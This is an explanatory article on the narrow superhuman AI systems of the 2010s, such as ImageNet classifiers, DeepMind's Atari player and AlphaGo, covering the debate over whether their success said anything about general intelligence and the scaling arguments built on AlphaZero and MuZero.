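# Narrow superhuman AI systems and the arrival of general-purpose models

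## The single-task systems of the 2010s

A single-task, or narrow, AI system is a trained program that performs only one task or one tightly defined family of tasks. During the 2010s, several such programs equalled or beat skilled people at labelling photographs, playing Atari video games and playing the board game Go. Many AI researchers argued that success at one task was no evidence about general intelligence, the ability to handle many different kinds of problem. Some also concluded that superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at nearly everything, was too far off to worry about. From about 2020, developers began to build single programs that could do many tasks, first with text and later with images, games and robots, and researchers had to ask how much of the older argument still held.

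Three examples from the 2010s come up repeatedly in the dispute: the image classifiers that competed on the ImageNet photo collection, and two programs from the London company DeepMind, an Atari player and the Go program AlphaGo.

### Neural networks, weights and training

All three are neural networks or contain them. A neural network is a long calculation that runs in layers. The input goes in as a list of numbers; for a photograph, these are the brightness values of its dots. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, the weights, and adds up the products. If the sum is positive the unit passes it on, and if it is negative the unit passes on zero. Leaving out a small constant, that is

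output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on up to the last layer, whose numbers are the answer: a score for each possible label, say, or for each possible move.

The weights hold everything the network has learned. Two networks with the same design but different weights can do entirely different things, and anyone who copies the weights copies the skill. Even a small network like the Atari player had about 1.5 million weights, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a follow-up that kept closely to the original design.

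Training sets the weights, which start out random, so the first answers are worthless. For each example, the training program measures how far the answer is from the one wanted, calculates which small change to each weight would shrink the gap, and makes all those changes. It repeats this millions of times. In supervised learning, a person has supplied the right answer for each example. In reinforcement learning, the program receives only a score, such as points in a game, and has to learn by trial and error which actions led to it.

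Versions of this idea go back to the 1960s. In *AI and Play, Part 2*, Hsu (2020) attributes its success from 2012 onwards to very large sets of examples and to graphics processors. Researchers gathered the examples from the internet and paid crowds of people to label them. Graphics processors are chips made for video games that are also good at the arithmetic neural networks use.

### ImageNet classifiers

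ImageNet was the best known of those large sets of examples. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 photographs in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the yearly competition that grew out of it. The competition used 1,000 of the categories. Every entrant trained on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then submitted guesses for new photographs whose labels the organisers kept back. Each photograph had one official label, and an entry could offer five guesses per photograph. The usual score, the top-5 error, is the share of photographs for which none of the five guesses matched the label.

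The best score in 2010, before neural networks took over, was an error of 28.2%. A neural network named AlexNet won in 2012 with 16.4%, and another, ResNet, reached 3.57% in 2015. A trained person gets about 5% of the photographs wrong under the same rule, so ResNet's result went round the world as "superhuman" vision. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25% and the organisers retired the classification contest. (All these figures are in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).)

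A classifier of this kind has one output for each of the thousand labels on the list. If a photograph shows something that is not on the list, the network still scores only those thousand labels. It does not mark where in the picture an object is; the organisers ran separate contests for that, with separately prepared training data. It also cannot answer questions about the scene.

The comparison with people also depends on the labels, which were less accurate than most users assumed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the validation photographs, on which researchers usually test their classifiers, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. They also found that 33.3% of the images deserved more than one label and 3.8% showed nothing from the list of categories. ResNet beat the human figure by about 1.5 percentage points. The labeling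 problems don't overturn that result, because the five-guess rule forgives many of the pictures with several objects and the hidden test photographs were a different set. They do mean that the winning networks beat people at matching a particular set of labels, some of which were wrong.

### DeepMind's Atari player

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a different problem, where nobody supplies the right answers. Their network received the last four screens of a video game, shrunk and converted to grey, and returned one number for each button the player could press. That number, written Q(s, a), estimates the total future score if the player takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible from then on, with later points counting for slightly less. The program mostly pressed the button with the highest number.

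Training rests on a consistency check. Suppose the program does a in situation s, gains r points, and lands in situation s′. Then its estimate for s should equal the points just gained plus its best estimate for what comes next:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount on later points, and the maximum is taken over the next possible actions a′. Where the two sides differ, the training program adjusts the weights to bring the left side closer to the right. The estimates are inaccurate at first, but the points r are real, and training on them over millions of frames corrects the estimates. The program also has to find good moves before it can learn from them, so it started by pressing buttons at random and reduced the share of random presses to one in ten over the first million frames. Because consecutive frames are similar, it kept the last million in memory and trained on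 random samples of them.

The researchers used the same design and, apart from one small timing change, the same settings for all seven games they tried. The network averaged 168 points at Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player, and also beat the expert at Enduro and Pong. At Seaquest it scored 1,705 against the expert's 28,010. The researchers attributed its poor results in some games to the need for long-term strategy.

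By 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues had extended the work to 49 games. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, they reported that the method reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. It still did badly on Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long exploration. The tester had practiced each game for about two hours, while the network had trained on about 38 days' worth of play. That training took roughly a week on one graphics processor, according to the 2015 follow-up.

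According to the methods section, the researchers trained a separate network on each of the 49 games. This is the most important detail for the later dispute. The network trained on Breakout learned nothing about Pong, and the number of outputs varied between networks because the games offered from 4 to 18 actions.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so a computer cannot check every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind narrowed the search with neural networks that pick out promising moves and estimate who is ahead.

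AlphaGo's training began with a neural network that learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. On positions it had not seen before, the network was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

A copy of the imitation network then trained through self-play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training program made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

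The researchers next trained a value network to estimate from a position alone which side would win. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. They then had the self-play network play 30 million new games and took one position from each. This nearly closed the gap, with an error of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

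During a match AlphaGo combined all this in a tree search, a look-ahead through possible continuations. At each step of an imagined game it picked the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u grows with P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result so far from trying that move, P is the probability the imitation network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore tried likely moves early and tried moves that kept turning out well more often. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast, rough game played out to the end. AlphaGo then made the move it had tried most often. The researchers found that the search worked better with the imitation network than with the stronger self-play one, and wrote that this was presumably because people consider a more varied range of good moves.

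An early version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version played Lee Sedol the following March. Like the earlier one, it had a policy network to suggest moves and a value network, as Okun reported from a Go summit in China in 2017. AlphaGo won four of the five games against Lee, the last on 15 March 2016. Plaat (2026) writes in *Learning to Play* that the result surprised the research community, which had thought play at that level was at least ten years away. Lee's only win, in the fourth game, depended on his move 78. An AlphaGo researcher told the University of Toronto that the program had given that move a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played.

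AlphaGo worked only on Go positions. Its networks took a Go board as input and returned Go moves or a prediction of the winner. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written shortly before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage noted that part of the search relied on features its designers had written by hand for the game.

### Four meanings of "general"

People used the word "general" freely about these systems, in at least four senses. After the Lee match, DeepMind's founders wrote on Google's blog that they had started the company in 2010 to create "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

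A *general method* is one learning procedure that people can rerun on many tasks, getting a separate network each time. The standard example is the Atari player, and Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* uses "a general purpose learning agent" in this sense. The 2013 paper's stated goal was "a single neural network agent" for as many games as possible, which referred to using the same design and settings for every game while training a separate network for each.

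A *general model* is one trained network, with one set of weights, that performs many tasks. For example, GPT-3, the language model OpenAI published in 2020, translates, summarises and answers questions with the same weights. None of the three programs above is a general model, although the ImageNet classifier is a less clear case because the number of tasks depends partly on how people count them. It distinguishes a thousand kinds of thing with one set of weights, and someone could call that a thousand tasks. Most researchers call it one, since the network does the same operation on the same kind of input every time.

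*Transfer* is better performance on one task because of training on another. In February 2018 DeepMind released IMPALA, which learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels, and time spent on one game seemed to help it at others, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Those tasks were all part of its training, but critics usually had in mind a harder kind of transfer, to tasks the network had never trained on.

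*Continued learning* means gaining new skills during use, after the main training is over, without losing the old ones. People do this all the time, as when a Go professional who loses to a new move looks out for it the next week. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, its researchers planned to spend weeks studying the games to find the weakness and improve the program themselves. Further training is no easy fix, because a network that trains on something new tends to lose skills it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

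A system can have any one of these without the others. Brundage distinguished the first two in 2016, when he wrote that progress so far had gone into "general approaches for building narrow systems" and that transfer had not yet had a success comparable to Atari or Go. The arguments below about game players, language models and robots depend on which of the four meanings is used, and people who seem to disagree are often using different ones.

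### Timeline, 2012–2026

- 2012: AlexNet wins the ImageNet competition with an error of 16.4%.
- December 2013: DeepMind publishes its first Atari results, on seven games.
- February 2015: *Nature* publishes the 49-game version of the Atari player.
- October 2015: AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0.
- December 2015: ResNet wins the ImageNet competition with an error of 3.57%.
- March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1.
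- May 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.
- October 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games.
- December 2017: DeepMind publishes AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).
- February 2018: DeepMind releases IMPALA.
- January 2019: DeepMind presents AlphaStar, which beats professionals at the strategy game StarCraft II.
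- May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3.
- November 2020: DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 comes first in the CASP protein-structure contest.
- May 2022: DeepMind publishes Gato, one network that plays Atari games, captions images and controls a robot arm.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- July 2023: Google DeepMind presents RT-2, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.
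- October 2024: Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind share the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.
- July 2025: A version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reaches the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- August 2026: Volkov and colleagues publish their corrected labels for ImageNet.

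## The argument that superhuman game play said nothing about general intelligence

Between 2015 and 2018, several senior AI researchers warned the public against reading too much into the new game-playing systems. They accepted the results but disputed the common inference that a machine able to beat the best Go players must be well on its way to human-like intelligence. Their reasons differed, and some made much stronger claims than others.

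### High skill in one area and none elsewhere

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, gave the fullest short statement of the position in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), which he finished in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He was arguing against the "singularity", the supposed point at which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence. He thought the idea depended on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which every animal species has its place and AI is gradually moving up. He preferred a view he credited to the AI researcher Aaron Sloman, that intelligence has many dimensions and AI is advancing in many directions.

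Suppose each system gets a list of scores, one each for Go, driving, reading and so on, and ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every entry. AlphaGo scores very high on Go and zero on everything else, so however much its Go score rises, it ranks neither above nor below a person who plays Go badly but can drive and read. On a single scale, by contrast, beating the best human player would put it above people.

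Bundy cited four famous systems as evidence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, a self-driving car from Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors, won a 2007 contest for driverless cars but could only drive. AlphaGo could only play Go, although Bundy granted that DeepMind had used similar techniques to build programs for other board games. IBM's Watson, which beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is the least clear case because the questions covered general knowledge, but its task was always to answer a quiz question. IBM was developing versions for healthcare, publishing and toys, and Bundy expected each to be just as narrow.

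Bundy, who called the new systems "idiot savants", also offered an explanation for why people misjudge them in his *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), a comment on a United States government report. Before AI, every intelligent thing anyone had met was an animal or a person, and all of them had some degree of general intelligence, so it was natural to assume that whatever plays Go at a world-class level could at least cope with driving a car.

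Oren Etzioni, who then ran the US-based Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used almost the same phrase in a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, where he called such systems "narrow savants". He said that the hallmark of human intelligence was its variety, the ability to play Go and also cross the street and make a decent omelette. A few months later he said that his six-year-old was a lot smarter than AlphaGo because the child could cross the street, "more or less" (quoted in Webb, 2017, *What AI needs is a dose of realism*).

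Etzioni also made an argument about how the systems learn. AlphaGo learned from 30 million recorded positions, but a student preparing for a college entrance exam cannot study 30 million earlier exams marked "successful" or "not successful". The student learns by reading books, taking advice and talking to people. If general intelligence depends on learning this way, a method that needs millions of marked examples will work only where somebody can supply them. AlphaGo's self-play was a partial exception, but it worked only because the rules of Go determine who has won.

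### Performance and competence

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) argued that people consistently overestimate machines because they mistake performance for competence. Performance is doing a particular thing well, and competence is the wider ability that normally lies behind it in a person. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who had directed the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

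People routinely infer competence from performance, which works when they judge other people but misleads them when they judge machines. Brooks (2017), in an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, gave the example of a traveller who asks a stranger for directions in a foreign city. If the stranger answers fluently and the directions make sense, the traveller will go on to ask how to pay for the bus. The inference is sound because somebody who can give directions can nearly always explain how to pay for the bus too, but machines lack this connection between abilities.

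Brooks's first example was chess. The programs of the time relied on tree search, which could beat anyone but could justify a move only by showing that it led to positions where the opponent had worse options. A human player can explain why a certain kind of move is good and teach it to a beginner. Brooks therefore argued that making the programs stronger brought nobody closer to human competence at chess, let alone at anything else.

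His second example was a photograph that a neural network had correctly labelled as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gives that label also knows where the baby is, but the network could only assign each pixel a probability of being part of a baby. It had no rule that pixels at opposite edges could not both belong to the same baby, or for how eyes and feet must be positioned relative to each other. Brooks thought it might also label a collage of baby body parts "baby". A robot could not use its output to work out where to reach to pick the baby up or where to hold the bottle.

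Part of this gap arose because the network was trained only to label images, and locating objects was a separate ImageNet contest. But this also supports Brooks's argument, because a person who can label an object in an image also knows where it is.

In 2017 Brooks added a stronger version of the example. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old can play. An image labeller could answer none of these questions because it could only label images. Brooks also claimed that AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not handle a small change in the rules, though a good human player would adapt. He cited no experiment, but for AlphaGo the claim follows fairly directly from the design. Programmers could have quickly given the search new rules, but the networks that guided it would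 still have suggested moves and predicted winners for the old game.

Brooks's distinction has also been applied to AI systems newer than the ones he had in mind. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) put it first among the four of Brooks's seven mistakes that he considered most relevant to the new excitement about AI.

### Why not join the narrow systems together?

Bundy rejected the idea that engineers could achieve general intelligence by putting specialist programs, such as one that plays Go and one that drives, under a controlling program that hands each task to whichever specialist can do it. He called this design the "Big Switch". His objection was that people routinely use several mental processes together on one task, while a switch only chooses between programs without combining them.

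Making an omelette shows the difficulty of building general intelligence from narrow specialists and a switch that chooses between them. The cook has to see whether the egg is setting, remember the recipe, control the pan and change plan if the heat is too high, and each of these depends on the others from moment to moment. If the switch gives the whole job to one specialist, it fails because no specialist has all the skills. If it divides the job among several, it has to coordinate their work, which is the hard part of the job. It also has no specialist for a task that nobody foresaw.

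Tomaso Poggio, an MIT neuroscientist, made the same argument at a conference in 2017. He had helped train Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and had been in Seoul when AlphaGo won. According to MIT Technology Review, he said that nobody knew how to build a general intelligence and that "gluing together" programs that play games or sort images would not do it. He pointed out that machines had surpassed people at arithmetic in the 1950s. This is a good historical argument, because people had once seen calculation as a mark of an able mind, and a machine's superhuman skill at it turned out to be little evidence that the machine could do anything else.

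Bundy and Poggio were both talking about combining finished programs. Engineers can instead train a single network on many tasks mixed together, so that the tasks share the same weights. This is called multitask training. Bundy's article does not consider it, and his objection to the Big Switch does not obviously apply to it, because the tasks would no longer be in separate programs with a switch between them.

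Bundy expected a future "zoo" of very different machines, each as intelligent as its task required. He thought this would hold even after scientists fully understood human thinking, and he borrowed an analogy with flight from the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden. Engineers know how birds fly and could build ever more exact copies of a bird at ever greater cost, but they build aeroplanes, helicopters and paragliders, which already do the job. This part of his argument assumes that a separate machine for each job will be cheaper than one machine for all of them.

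### Marcus on transfer

Bundy, Brooks and Poggio mostly based their arguments on the nature of the systems, while Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, focused on how they failed. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had founded an AI company, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He traced most of them to a single cause: the networks do well on cases close to their training examples and break down on cases further from them.

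Marcus illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks on a very simple rule, to return the number they were given. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, so that 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. He trained the networks only on even numbers. They then handled some new even numbers but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14.

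The way training adjusts weights explains this. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the ones place never switched on during training. Training changes a weight in proportion to the input it receives, so the weights leading out of that unit stayed at their random starting values. Meanwhile, the output unit for the ones place learned to always output 0. Given 15, which is 1111 in binary, the network copied the first three digits and put a 0 at the end, producing 1110, or 14. Adding units and layers did not help.

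Marcus found the same pattern in the systems of the 2010s. He denied that DeepMind's Atari player had any concept of a wall or a tunnel, though people had said that after four hours of training on Breakout it realised the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested A3C, a later and more efficient DeepMind method, on slightly altered versions of Breakout. It failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Vicarious had an interest in this result because it was promoting an alternative method in the same paper, but Marcus's own company had seen similar failures in a slalom game.

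He also cited a language test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They took sixteen networks that answered questions by picking out words in a passage, and added a misleading sentence to each passage. One passage was about Super Bowl quarterbacks, and the added sentence described a quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". Average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

These results are much better evidence than the observation that AlphaGo cannot drive. Nobody had trained AlphaGo to drive, so its failure there shows little about what such a network could learn. A3C had trained on Breakout but failed when the paddle was higher, which suggests that even within its one task it had learned something shallower than its score implied. The results do not settle how far this weakness would persist with broader training. The 1997 networks failed on odd numbers because their training set contained none, and a network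 trained on both odd and even numbers would not have had that problem. Marcus's conclusion also depends on real life always presenting plenty of cases outside any training set, which he believed it would, particularly in language.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs like this:

1. Each of the celebrated systems performs one task and has no ability outside it.
2. A person who is excellent at one difficult task can usually manage many others. A machine can have the one skill without the rest.
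3. So a superhuman score on one task is no evidence that a machine has general intelligence, or nearly has it.
4. General intelligence requires abilities that these systems lack, such as carrying knowledge from one task to another, using several skills together, and learning from a few examples or from advice.
5. Improving single-task systems, building more of them or joining them together does not produce those abilities.
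6. So general intelligence is a separate problem, and success with single-task systems is no progress towards it.

The weak claim, in the third line, concerns a particular system and what people may infer from its score, while the strong claim, in the sixth line, concerns the whole direction of research. Someone can consistently accept the weak claim and reject the strong one by holding that AlphaGo was narrow but that the techniques behind it would help to build something general.

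The step from one to the other depends on the fifth line, a prediction about methods that had weaker evidence behind it than the rest. The critics could point to sixty years of disappointed hopes, the failure of calculators and chess programs to lead to anything broader, and weaknesses in the networks of the day, but all of this evidence concerned systems people had already built.

All of the critics held the weak claim. On the strong one they were less united than their shared tone suggests.

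The clearest example is Poggio, who said he did not think the recent successes were bringing the world closer to human intelligence. He expected the next breakthroughs to come from neuroscience.

Brooks argued that progress in chess programs was no evidence about general intelligence, and compared it to improvements in car engines, which are no evidence about warp drives. He was much more careful about neural networks. In 2015 he wrote that researchers had no idea whether the approach would reach a dead end. He recalled that many of them had once been sure, wrongly, that backpropagation, the method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights, had no future. In 2017 he thought people were most likely underestimating AI's long-run effects, although he placed general intelligence much further off than most commentators did.

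Bundy thought science could eventually understand and reproduce every aspect of human thinking. He doubted that this would happen soon, mainly because he had lived through several earlier waves of excitement. He also expected the areas where machines do well to widen gradually, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of no progress at all.

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and combine it with older techniques that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He was firm that neural networks would not be enough by themselves, but on his view they were part of the solution, so the strong claim that superhuman game play said nothing about general intelligence is false as stated.

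Etzioni stayed closest to the weak claim. When DeepMind built a neural network with an added memory that could find routes on a subway map, he called it an important but small step towards reasoning. He thought human-level AI was at least 25 years away, though, based partly on a survey of fellows of the main American AI society.

Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, published beside Bundy's article, called the jump from current learning methods to superintelligence "more than fanciful". They argued that nearly all the advances were in narrow tasks, and that nearly all depended on large sets of labelled examples, while most of the world's data has no labels. They also observed that AI progress comes in irregular and often unanticipated spurts, which weakens their own forecast. If breakthroughs arrive without warning, the lack of visible progress towards generality in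 2017 was poor evidence about how far away it was.

### The tests the critics named

Several of these authors said what a machine would have to do to impress them, which makes the argument easier to check than most arguments about intelligence.

- **Read a chapter and answer questions about it.** Etzioni said that a ten-year-old could do this and no program could.
- **Pass an eighth-grade science exam**, the kind American pupils take at about 13. The Allen Institute offered a $50,000 prize, and more than 780 teams worked on it for several months. None scored above 60%, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions. The best entries searched science texts for words that often occur together, so that "iron" would go with "electricity" in a question about conductors.
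- **Cross a street, and make an omelette.** These were Etzioni's examples of ordinary physical skill.
- **Locate the baby in the picture**, see that a collage of body parts is not a baby, and answer simple questions about a Frisbee game. These come from Brooks.
- **Understand a one-page computer program** as well as a student does after a month of a first programming course. This was also Brooks's, aimed at the idea that AI systems would soon be rewriting their own code.
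- **Answer common-sense questions** that nobody has trained the system on. Marcus's examples included whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt.
- **Watch any video and answer open-ended questions about it**, such as what the main character wants.
- **Assemble a tent or a set of shelves** from the instructions, with a robot and without vast amounts of trial and error.
- **Learn one shooting game and play another better because of it**, even though the second has entirely different images and equipment.

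The last three are also Marcus's, and he warned that no single challenge was likely to be enough, a caution that applies to the whole list. An engineer could build a machine that only makes omelettes, and Bundy would have counted it as another narrow system. Passing these tests is evidence of general intelligence only if one system passes many of them, and the evidence is stronger if nobody prepared the system for each one. Etzioni's remark about variety implies this.

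### A narrow product from a general method

Critics noticed early on that the argument drew conclusions about the science behind the programs from the narrowness of the programs themselves. In a letter to the magazine that had published Bundy's article, Myriam Abramson called it a "false premise" to argue from four applications that were narrow by design. Deep learning had brought image and speech recognition to benchmark scores comparable with human ones, and the same techniques were spreading into many products. She thought one could imagine general intelligence growing out of these techniques.

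Bundy answered that AI systems were narrow not only by design but also because nobody had yet managed to build a general one, and that goal still looked distant. Bundy thought Abramson was making the mistake he himself had described, extrapolating from spectacular success in one area to success everywhere. His reply is fair as a description of 2017, but it leaves open whether the existing techniques could produce a general system.

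The objection is stronger when it uses the Atari player as its example. Deep Blue was built only to play chess. Each trained Atari network was just as narrow, but the procedure that produced the networks was not tied to any game. Describing every system from Deep Blue to AlphaGo as a single-task program leaves out this change.

Marcus anticipated the objection. He acknowledged that the Atari player needed no advance knowledge of the games or even their rules, but he held that a system that learns many games separately does not pass his game-playing test, because nothing it learns in one game helps it in the next. He was right about the Atari player. But Abramson's objection requires only that the learning procedure might one day be applied to something broader than a game, even if the separate networks share nothing.

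Martin Smith, another reader of the magazine, accepted that raw computing power does not produce general intelligence and that solving a narrow problem differs from solving problems in general. But he thought the field might be a single conceptual breakthrough away, after which the existing computers, sensors and algorithms would quickly come into use. Nobody could say whether that would take a day or ten years. Smith had no evidence that only one breakthrough was missing, though Bundy also had little evidence for his view that the field needed many.

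The disagreement is over what would count as "something broader". If doing a single task well required knowledge of nearly everything, a general method applied to that task would produce a general model, and the game players would have been narrow because of the games, not the method. Understanding language is the obvious candidate for such a task, but Marcus concluded that deep learning was the wrong tool for it. He argued that the number of possible sentences and meanings is unlimited and that people constantly meet new ones, so no set of training examples could cover them.

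## The argument that general methods and more computing power would suffice

Marcus thought that no training set could cover language. Other researchers expected the weaknesses he listed to shrink as networks, training sets and computers grew. They argued that AI had progressed through simple methods that could use ever more computing power, and that scaling up these methods would produce breadth as well as skill. Their evidence came from the history of the field, the programs DeepMind built after AlphaGo and, from 2020, measurements of language models.

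### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computing. During a typical project a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computing power, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. A little later far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the earlier program. Researchers could in principle pursue both approaches, but Sutton thought that built-in knowledge tends to make a program harder to scale up.

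He gave four cases. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, with self-play added. In a speech recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

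Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. He argued that they should leave out their own ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetry, and let the system discover whatever it needs.

His history selects cases that fit the argument and does not count those that do not. As he granted, modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, and designing it required some knowledge about images. The lesson also concerns general methods rather than general models, so the case for a single network with broad abilities needs a further argument.

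### How much of AlphaGo's strength came from hardware

Brundage had already found support for the importance of computing power in DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo. The smallest version used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, and the largest used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. The software was the same, but the Elo ratings ranged from about 2,200, an amateur's level, to well over 3,000, a professional's. A player rated 800 points higher than an opponent should win about 99 games in 100.

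Brundage thought this made AlphaGo less of a scientific leap than it looked. DeepMind's published comparison with older Go programs used a version with eight graphics processors. With only one, AlphaGo would have come out only slightly ahead of the leading programs Crazy Stone and Zen. He also pointed to the size of the team, which had 15 to 20 people, several with long experience of computer Go. But AlphaGo's network could beat every existing program without any search, so the extra hardware only partly explained its strength.

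He took the same figures as a sign that the methods would scale. Extending the trend to about five minutes of thinking per move, he estimated that more hardware and time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee Sedol's level. He also said people should consider the methods more general if self-play without human games reached similar strength, or if the same kind of network became superhuman at other games. DeepMind reported both results within two years.

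### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned from human games, and its search used features its designers wrote for Go. DeepMind's next three programs each relied on less human knowledge than the one before.

AlphaGo Zero came first, in October 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program learned entirely from games against itself, starting with random moves. Its only input was the black and white stones, with no hand-written features. It no longer played out fast, rough games to judge a position, and a single network now suggested moves and predicted the winner.

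After each self-play game, the training program adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

In the first part, v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result. In the second, p is the probability the network gave to each move and π is the share of the search devoted to that move. The second part is smallest when p matches π. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses, so the network has a slightly stronger player to imitate. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

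After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It played on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the earlier version had used 48. Its search still used the rules of Go. It also made use of the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go.

Two months later, **AlphaZero** dropped the symmetry tricks, which do not work in chess, and used nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100-game matches against the strongest available programs. AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It also beat AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games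 to 40, but that version of AlphaGo Zero had trained for only three days, and DeepMind had trained its best Go programs for about a hundred times as long as AlphaZero.

In peer-reviewed results published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest, and it won 61% of games against its Go-only predecessor, according to Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told the magazine that AlphaZero could learn such knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs". Those chips generated the self-play games. AlphaGo's successors needed much less hardware to play a match, but training them took a very large amount of computing.

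AlphaZero also had game knowledge built in. The researchers gave it the full rules, which its search used to work out the position after each imagined move. They designed the network's inputs and outputs to fit each game's board and pieces, scaled the random exploration to the typical number of legal moves in that game, and trained a separate network for each game.

**MuZero**, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), replaced the rules inside its search with three learned functions. The first turns the board or the last few screens into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns a new hidden state and the points gained. The third takes a hidden state and returns suggested moves and an expected result. The search looks ahead by applying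 the second function repeatedly. Training requires only that the predicted points, moves and results be accurate, so the hidden state need not resemble a real board.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly beat it at Go, with a smaller network. It also played all 57 games in the standard Atari set, which AlphaZero could not do because its search relies on known rules, and Atari games don't provide them. MuZero's median score across those games was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier method, which it beat in 42 of the games.

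MuZero still received the list of legal moves at the actual position, though not at imagined ones. Its designers also gave it the last 8 positions as input in Go and shogi, the last 100 in chess (to recognise draws) and the last 32 screens in Atari. They set 800 imagined games per move for board games and 50 for Atari. They again trained a separate network for each game, so MuZero was a more general method than AlphaGo but not a general model.

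### Langford's doubt

John Langford, then at Microsoft Research, published *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* in 2016 on the blog of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. He pointed out that Monte Carlo tree search, which at the time judged positions by playing random games to the end, had worked unusually well in Go for a decade. He wrote that it was therefore unclear whether AlphaGo's method would extend even to board games where such search worked less well. He added "Maybe?" and said it would be interesting to see.

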